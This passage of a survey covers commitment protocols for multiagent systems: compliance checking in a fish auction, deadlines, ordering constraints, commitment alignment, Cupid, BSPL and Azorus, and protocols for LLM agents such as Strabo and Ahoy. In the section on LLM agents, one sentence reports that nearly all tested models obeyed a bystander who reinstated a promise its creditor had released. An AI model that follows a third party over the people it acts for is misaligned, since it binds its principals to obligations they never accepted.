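Yolum and Singh prove that the resulting machine is deterministic, meaning that a message never leads to two different states, and that it allows nothing the commitment machine forbids. It can, however, omit a legitimate move, because the compiler adds no transition when several states follow from a message and none of them includes all the others. The designer can prevent this by adding states that combine the existing ones. Then, for every permitted run from the starting state, the compiled machine has a run that achieves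 at least as much, possibly with fewer messages. The compiled machine no longer represents commitments, so an agent that has only this machine knows which messages it may send but not who owes what.

### Checking compliance in a fish auction

In Venkatraman and Singh's *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999), agents check each other's behaviour from the messages they have seen, because neither a plan nor a compiled machine can make another agent keep its commitments. Their example is a fish auction in which the auctioneer announces a price and each bidder answers yes or no. If exactly one bidder says yes, that bidder gets the fish. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody says yes and raises it if several do. In the run they trace, two bidders refuse a price of 50, and the first bidder then accepts 40.

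In the fish auction protocol, an auctioneer who announces a price commits to selling at that price if exactly one bidder accepts. A bidder who says yes commits to paying if the fish arrives. A refusal changes no commitments. The protocol also contains metacommitments, which release the auctioneer from the commitment if more than one bidder accepts and the buyer from paying if the fish is spoiled.

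An observer first has to put the messages in order, which is difficult because the agents share no clock. Each agent therefore keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter for every agent. It adds one to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and attaches the list to each message it sends as a timestamp. When a message arrives, the agent also raises any of its other counters that are lower than those in the message to match them. One timestamp is later than another if none of its counters is smaller and at least one is larger.

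Each timestamp lists the counters for the auctioneer, the first bidder and the second bidder, in that order. The bidders' refusals of 50 have the timestamps [1, 2, 0] and [2, 0, 2]. Neither timestamp is later than the other, so the record does not show which refusal came first. The new price of 40 reaches the first bidder with the timestamp [5, 2, 2], which is later than both. Sending this price is the auctioneer's fifth step, after sending two announcements and receiving two refusals. The first bidder then accepts at [5, 4, 2].

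The observer arranges the messages it has sent or received in this partial order, which gives it a local model of the interaction. It then tests the model against the protocol, written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things develop over time. In simplified form, the condition on a bidder who has said yes is:

AG(fish → AF money)

Here A means "on every path", G "at every moment" and F "at some moment from now on". The formula requires that whenever the fish has arrived, the money eventually follows.

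Engineers usually apply this technique, called model checking, to a program's design before running it. That is impossible when a vendor keeps the design secret, so Venkatraman and Singh apply it to the messages from an actual run. A violation shows that something is wrong with the system, but an agent that complies in one run may still fail to comply in the next.

If messages have no fixed order, a full model has to include every order in which they might have occurred, and its size could grow exponentially. Venkatraman and Singh prove that the observer can reach the same verdict using the much smaller partial order. The proof depends on rules about whom an agent must notify. For example, an agent that delegates a commitment must tell both the new debtor and the creditor. These rules ensure that the message creating a commitment and the one finally resolving it always have a definite order.

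The rules also ensure that a creditor sees both the message that creates a commitment and the one that resolves it. If the winning bidder backs out, the auctioneer can establish this alone. A bidder who has said yes and received no fish cannot tell alone whether the auctioneer broke its commitment. The other bidder may also have said yes, which would have freed the auctioneer, and the first bidder does not see that message. The vector clock may show that the other bidder did something, but not what.

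An agent reaches the same verdict from its local model as it would from the complete record if it sees all the commitments that the specification mentions. The two bidders can therefore detect a cheating auctioneer by pooling their records, and in a traditional market, where everybody shouts, anyone who hears all the bids can detect the cheating. When Alessia buys a camera from Bianca, she can check compliance because she is the creditor, but being the creditor is not enough when messages between other agents can cancel what she is owed.

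The check assumes that messages are delivered reliably, since a lost payment message would make an honest bidder look like a defaulter. It also assumes that agents timestamp their messages honestly, although an agent willing to default might well forge timestamps too. Venkatraman and Singh suggest that the context could ask for certified logs before penalising anyone, which would help with forgery but requires an authority to certify them.

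They also treat the delivery of fish as a message from the auctioneer, and assume that an agent sends such a message only when the delivery is real. The logic cannot distinguish a delivery from a false report of one, so the bidder has to check for the fish himself. Even when the assumptions hold, the check only detects violations and does not enforce payment. An unpaid auctioneer who has handed over the fish can complain to the bidder, report him to the context or warn others, but may never get the money.

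Singh and Chopra (2009) distinguish compliance from alignment, which is agreement between agents about what their commitments are. Two honest agents can be misaligned if they have seen different messages.

### Deadlines

The auction formula, like Singh's basic formula for a commitment, has no deadline, so a bidder who says nothing may still pay later. Yolum and Singh's test has the same weakness. They call a run complete when no unconditional commitment is pending and count any still pending at the end as violations, but the event calculus rules do not specify when a run has ended.

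In *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents* (2003), Mallya, Yolum and Singh attached time intervals to the conditions of commitments. A condition can require something to hold at some moment in an interval, such as a delivery between Monday and Friday, or throughout it, such as a network connection during business hours. The two kinds differ in when satisfaction and violation can be established. A delivery satisfies the commitment as soon as it happens, but the creditor cannot establish a violation before the end of Friday. A single failure of the network connection violates the commitment, but the provider cannot show compliance until the business day ends.

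Intervals can also be nested. A week's free car rental in January means that a seven-day period begins at some moment in January and the car is free throughout it. Before relying on a commitment, an agent can compare such intervals to detect whether the commitment is worthless. In one example, a hotel offers a coupon that expires today for a discount available only in the spring.

In another example, a company rents out a car on a Friday and commits that the car will run until Monday or the company will replace it, but it offers replacements only until closing time on Friday. If the car breaks down on Saturday, the customer can't get a replacement. By Mallya and colleagues' formula, the company has then violated its commitment, because neither alternative came true. Since the violation gives the customer only grounds for complaint, the analysis is more useful before the customer signs.

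Mallya and colleagues did not combine deadlines with the auction check, leaving that to later work. Doing so would require a change of formula and a source of calendar time that all the parties accept, because vector clocks count steps, not hours.

### Orderings that commitments leave out

Deadlines still do not settle which of two things must come first. Bianca's commitment to send a camera if Alessia pays allows her to send it before the payment, and usually nobody minds. But some rules require a particular order, and Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues object in *Constitutive and Regulative Specifications of Commitment Protocols* (2011) that commitments alone cannot express them. For example, a purchase protocol may require payment before shipment, and in a democratic assembly nobody may speak before obtaining the floor.

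The earlier protocols imposed some orderings, but by other means. Yolum and Singh used preconditions, such as that payment counts only after delivery. Venkatraman and Singh assumed that software between each agent and the rest of the system makes the agent keep to its turn. Baldoni and colleagues object that preconditions hide a rule about conduct inside the definition of an action. The designer cannot change the rule without redefining the action, and the agents cannot break it. Making a rule impossible to break is called regimentation, which Singh wanted to avoid.

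Baldoni and colleagues keep the two kinds of rule apart, following the philosopher John Searle. Constitutive rules say what an action counts as, and regulative rules say how agents should conduct an activity that already exists. Their protocols define messages by their effects on commitments and facts, as Singh's do, and add a separate set of constraints in a language called 2CL. One constraint might require that "paid" come before "sent", which in temporal logic is:

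¬sent U paid

The U means "until", so the formula says that the goods are not sent until somebody has paid. It does not require that anyone ever pay or send the goods. Some other constraints require that one condition eventually follow another, and some combine both kinds of requirement. A run is legal if the commitment machine accepts it and it satisfies all the constraints. Agents can still break a constraint and face the consequences.

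The constraints apply to conditions rather than particular messages, so if a shop that took only cash begins to accept cards, "paid before sent" covers the new method without any change. A designer can also adapt a protocol by changing only its constraints. In the Contract Net Protocol, where an agent invites others to propose to do a task, one constraint requires a proposal to follow an invitation. Removing that constraint would allow unsolicited proposals using the same messages.

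Unlike Singh's commitments, a free-standing constraint has no debtor, so it can be unclear who is responsible when it is violated. Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011), in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, give the example of a rule that a physician's referral must come before a surgeon's procedure. If the surgeon operates without a referral, it is unclear whether the physician should have acted sooner or the surgeon should have waited. They propose putting some orderings inside commitments, as in C(x, y, true, a before b), which makes x answerable to y for both events and their order. The debtor then needs enough control to fulfil the commitment, so a surgeon who takes this one on should first get the physician to commit to making the referral.

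This proposal suggests that the objection applies more to the early protocols than to Singh's definition of a commitment, which never required the consequent to be a simple fact. Even the rule about speaking in an assembly could be a commitment that each member owes to the assembly, in line with Singh's 1999 treatment of norms. The case for 2CL is then mainly about design, because a rule that applies to everybody is easier to find and change when it is written in one place. Singh's later information protocols handle ordering differently, requiring a message to wait only for the information it needs.

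## How agents agree on commitments without a central record

Honest agents can be misaligned if they see the same messages in different orders. Suppose Bianca offers Alessia a camera, gets no reply, and repeats the offer just as Alessia sends a rejection, so the two messages cross. Bianca sees the rejection last and concludes that her offer no longer stands, while Alessia sees the second offer last and concludes that she can still get the camera by paying. If Alessia pays, she will expect a camera that Bianca doesn't believe she owes.

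### Alignment

Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, use this case, with a bookseller in Bianca's place, to show that agents can fall out of step even when they give every message the same meaning. They call a system aligned if the debtor infers every commitment that the creditor infers. If S(x) stands for everything x can infer from the messages it has sent and received, the condition for every debtor x and creditor y is:

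C(x, y, r, u) ∈ S(y) ⇒ C(x, y, r, u) ∈ S(x)

The condition must hold in every possible run, but only at moments when no message is in transit and the agents have sent each other all required notices. It applies in one direction only, so it does no harm if Bianca believes she owes Alessia a camera that Alessia doesn't expect.

Agents could keep their records consistent by acknowledging every message, but Bianca would then need Alessia's approval before she could cancel or even discharge a commitment. Chopra and Singh reject this as incompatible with autonomy. Their solution combines a new semantics for the operations, message patterns for delegation and assignment, and constraints on what agents must tell each other.

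The semantics compares commitments by strength. C(x, y, r, u) is stronger than C(x, y, s, v) if s entails r and u entails v. The stronger commitment requires no more of the creditor and binds the debtor to at least as much. Bianca makes a stronger commitment if she adds a lens at the same price. Under the new rules, an offer has no effect if the same commitment or a stronger one has held before. Alessia therefore disregards the repeated offer, and both agents conclude that Bianca owes nothing. A rejection or cancellation has no effect if a strictly stronger commitment is in force. Otherwise, it removes the commitment and all weaker ones. If a rejection arrives before the offer, as when a reply to a group email arrives before the original, the agents treat the offer as already made and rejected.

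These rules prevent Bianca from repeating an offer that Alessia has turned down. She has to either improve the offer or attach a new reference number to the payment and the camera so that it counts as a different deal.

To delegate a commitment, Bianca sends an instruction to another dealer, who then sends Alessia a message creating the dealer's own commitment to her. The instruction alone changes nothing. The 2002 rule did not require the dealer to send anything, but under both rules the dealer has no choice about taking on the debt. Bianca also remains committed unless she cancels separately, which protects Alessia if the dealer turns out to be penniless.

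The constraints require a creditor to tell the debtor when the antecedent becomes true, and a debtor to tell the creditor when the consequent becomes true. In one example, Alice has committed to meeting Bob at a lake if the sky is clear. She is in a basement, so Bob has to tell her that the sky is clear. Chopra and Singh call such constraints weak because they only require agents to send messages, never to wait for them.

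If Bianca's cancellation and Alessia's payment cross in transit, Alessia believes that Bianca owes her the camera, while Bianca believes that the payment came too late. Neither has the better claim, so the protocol must specify in advance which message takes priority. If the payment takes priority, Bianca must create the commitment again when the money arrives. If the cancellation takes priority, Alessia must release Bianca from the commitment. The two then agree, but Alessia has paid for a camera she won't get, and only a separate commitment would entitle her to a refund.

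Chopra and Singh prove that their rules guarantee alignment if the network loses no messages and delivers messages from one agent to another in the order they were sent. In *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (2015), they criticised this method. Ordered delivery requires storage and causes delays, and a busy system may never reach a moment with no messages in transit. Separate deals also interfere with each other. Suppose Alessia pays for two cameras just as Bianca cancels one. Alessia infers a single, stronger commitment to deliver both. If cancellations prevail, she has to release Bianca from that combined commitment and loses her claim to both cameras.

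The 2015 method assigns every commitment to a transaction. Cancelling or releasing a commitment permanently ends its whole transaction without affecting others. Messages can then arrive in any order, as long as they eventually arrive, and designers no longer have to decide whether a cancellation or a payment takes precedence. The drawback is that an agent can't drop one item from a transaction and keep the rest.

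### From recorded events to commitments

*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) introduced a language that computes the state of a commitment from a database of business events. The designer specifies which events create, detach and discharge the commitment, with deadlines where needed. Cupid turns this specification into queries that find the commitments in each state. A commitment expires if its antecedent is not met by the deadline, and the debtor then owes nothing. One commitment can also depend on the state of another, so a designer can specify a refund that falls due when the seller violates a commitment to deliver.

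Cupid defines what events mean, but not which events can happen. Singh's information protocols, which he had designed in 2011, define which can happen. They are written in the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). Each BSPL message lists pieces of information and marks which the sender must already know and which the sender creates by sending the message. For example, a bank cannot transfer money until it knows the payment details in the customer's instruction. A sender can create each piece only once per transaction, so if two of its messages would create the same piece, it can send only one of them. The protocol does not otherwise restrict the order of messages. Each agent can use its own record to work out what it may send, without asking a central monitor.

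A protocol may still leave one party unaware of an event on which its commitment depends. In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) give the example of a customer who pays an escrow service instead of the merchant. The customer infers that the merchant must now ship the goods, but the merchant has not heard about the payment. Tosca takes a set of Cupid commitments and a BSPL protocol and automatically adds messages that agents can use to forward such information. The extended protocol is free of deadlocks and contradictory messages if the original was.

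Late deliveries cause a similar problem. When a shipper delivers late directly to the customer, the customer infers a violation that the merchant cannot see, and the two never agree unless the merchant receives a forwarded notice. King and colleagues show that agents enacting the extended protocol progress towards alignment. But a BSPL protocol only permits messages and does not require agents to send them, so the agents still have to forward what they know.

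### A purchase that the buyer cannot follow

*Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) brought Cupid and BSPL into the programming of individual agents. An Azorus agent decides what to do using its beliefs, goals and plans, which other agents never need to inspect.

In the main example, a seller makes an offer to a buyer. The buyer can accept it and can instruct a bank to pay. The bank transfers the money to the seller, who either ships the goods to the buyer or sends a refund to the bank. The offer creates two commitments from the seller to the buyer. The first is to ship within five time units of payment, if sufficient payment comes within five units of the offer. The second is to refund the money within two units if the seller violates the first.

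Suppose the seller makes the offer at time 0, the bank transfers enough money at time 3, and the seller then does nothing. If messages arrive instantly, applying the Azorus rules to the messages each party has seen gives the following conclusions.

| Time | Event | Seller's conclusion | Buyer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seller makes the offer | both commitments exist | both commitments exist |
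| 3 | Bank transfers the money | shipment due before 8 | no change |
| 5 | Time for payment runs out | no change | the offer has expired |
| 8 | No shipment | violation; refund due before 10 | no change |
| 10 | No refund | second violation | no change |

The buyer knows it instructed the bank, but the transfer message goes only to the seller. The rules treat a payment missing from an agent's record as one that never happened, so the buyer concludes at time 5 that the offer has lapsed, although its money has reached the seller. The buyer would not see a refund either, because the seller sends refunds to the bank.

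Under the 2009 definition, this is not misalignment, because the debtor infers more than the creditor does. But the situation defeats Singh's purpose in making commitments public, since the buyer cannot detect or prove the violation. Separate notices of the transfer and of any refund would fix this. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring commitments in Azorus requires either alignment techniques or shared records.

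Even if agents send each other notices, they could still disagree about whether a deadline was met. Each Azorus agent timestamps the messages it sends and receives with its own time. Suppose the deadline for a shipment is time 8, and the seller reports the shipment just before then but the buyer receives the report just after. The seller would count the shipment as on time, while the buyer, if it knew the deadline, would count it as late. They would have to agree on whose timestamp to use.

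The refund commitment also has gaps. If the payment arrives at time 6, the offer has expired without a violation, so the seller owes neither the goods nor a refund and can keep the money. Chopra and colleagues suggest in one passage that a late transfer would trigger the refund, but under their formal rules it does not. If the seller ships at time 9, it owes a refund but can no longer send one, because the protocol allows only one of the two. A designer could fix both gaps, for example by adding a commitment to return late payments and by letting a late shipment count in place of the refund.

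The protocol has 658 maximal runs, which continue until no agent may send another message. In one of them, the seller ships while the buyer's acceptance is still in transit. The same freedom allows a standstill in which the buyer waits for the goods and the seller for the money, without either violating anything.

Chopra and colleagues implemented Azorus but evaluated it conceptually, by comparing short programs that each lack one of its parts. A seller's program without commitments ships after any transfer, even one that came too late to bind the seller. A program without the protocol may send both the goods and the refund. These comparisons show what kinds of mistakes Azorus can prevent, but not how often programmers would make them.

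### Protocols for language-model agents

In frameworks such as LangGraph and AutoGen, a central program assigns tasks to several LLM agents and controls the workflow. Chopra and Singh (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming* that this approach does not suit agents that represent different people or firms. They say that LLMs are unreliable and that an LLM's actions can create or violate commitments for which somebody is accountable. A central program also has no authority over another party's agent. In a sale, for example, the buyer's program can't create the seller's agent or decide what it will do.

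The argument from autonomy is stronger because better models would not change who controls the seller. Reliability still matters. In experiments on promises, Wei and colleagues found that nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise after its creditor had released it. Chopra and Singh propose that the parties agree on a formal protocol and its meaning, and that each then builds its own agent, which may use an LLM to decide what to send.

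In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) tested whether such protocols can work with an industry standard, the Google-led Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for shopping by AI agents. They modelled its checkout process in Langshaw, a language that specifies who may supply each piece of information, which actions depend on others and which exclude each other. This exposed UCP's unstated assumption that the shopper's agent waits for each reply before sending its next request. If the agent changes an order and completes the checkout without waiting, the merchant may receive the completion first and place an order the shopper did not intend.

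Christie and colleagues' shopping agent completed checkouts with Google's reference server through a bridge that translated the messages. The agent took 97 lines of code and the bridge took 163, compared with 915 for Google's client. The test showed that the approach is feasible but did not check conformance exhaustively. Strabo represents rules about messages rather than commitments, so it determines when a merchant may confirm an order but not what the merchant owes if the goods never arrive. Its agents also share a server that holds the state of the checkout, and Christie and colleagues leave running the checkout without a shared server to future work.

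In *Ahoy*, Joshi, Singh and Chopra used an LLM, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to choose messages. The user picks protocols and roles from a list and describes a goal in ordinary language. A program called an adapter works out which messages the protocol currently allows. The LLM chooses among them and fills in the details, and the adapter checks the result before sending it.

In one test, an Ahoy agent asked for quotes for a pen and accepted the $4 quote over the $5 one. In another, the same agent acted as a buyer in one protocol and a merchant in a second, and did not confuse the two over 20 messages in 70 seconds. It chose express delivery when the user wanted the pen as soon as possible and standard delivery when the user wanted the cheapest option. The adapter never had to reject a message, but it had already limited the LLM to permitted messages. The tests covered only a handful of scenarios,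 with a single model and no system for comparison.

Ahoy, too, represents only message rules, so an agent could follow its protocol and still offer goods that its owner does not have. Joshi and colleagues suggest that future agents should ask their users before making a new commitment but not before routinely discharging an old one, a distinction that agents could make only if they represented commitments.

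### What current industry protocols leave out

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects LLM applications to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks and track their progress. Joshi and colleagues object that A2A reduces all communication to delegation, whereas a purchase protocol needs separate messages for offering, accepting and rejecting.

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026), by two IBM authors outside Singh's group, examines what protocols such as MCP and A2A leave to the application. In its example, an airline's agent books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. A hotel may revise its offer after somebody has checked the original for compliance, and the airline may then accept the revision. The protocols can support this exchange, but the application has to establish that the check covered the accepted version, that the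 airline's agent had authority to accept it, and that the hotel reserved the rooms. If it doesn't, the resulting commitment can lack support even though every task succeeded.

Eberhardt and Habiba explored a shared record in which each signed message refers to the exact version of the message it answers. Agents using such a record would still need alignment, because competing hotels must not see each other's terms. Each hotel could therefore see only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline could see them all. They did not measure whether the shared record worked better than direct messages with equivalent controls.

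They also point out that agents with identical records can still interpret an obligation differently. If Bianca and Alessia shared a log, both could see that Alessia rejected the first offer before she received the second, but they would still need a rule about whether her rejection covers both offers.

There is a good case for leaving such rules out of a general protocol. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 agent protocols and finds that most offer little help with shared meaning. According to the paper, earlier languages that offered more, such as FIPA-ACL, did not fare better because they relied on formal vocabularies that were hard to scale and awkward to combine with web software. FIPA-ACL defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, so its difficulties are not direct evidence against commitments. But somebody has to write commitment specifications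 too, and the gaps in the Azorus refund show how easily even a short one can go wrong.

Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, built the same system once with each protocol. One LLM agent drafted a software model from a written description, and two others checked its syntax and meaning. The MCP version was simpler, but the programmers had to manage the conversation and task progress themselves. A2A had built-in support for both but made the system substantially more complex. Commitments would have added more work for little benefit, because a single workflow coordinated all the agents and its developers could inspect how each was built.

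Two firms trading with each other don't have that access, so they need to agree on what an acceptance commits each of them to, whether in the protocol, their applications or a contract. They can do this without replacing the simpler protocol. Strabo added formal rules on top of UCP without changing Google's server, and a layer of commitments could use the same kind of bridge.
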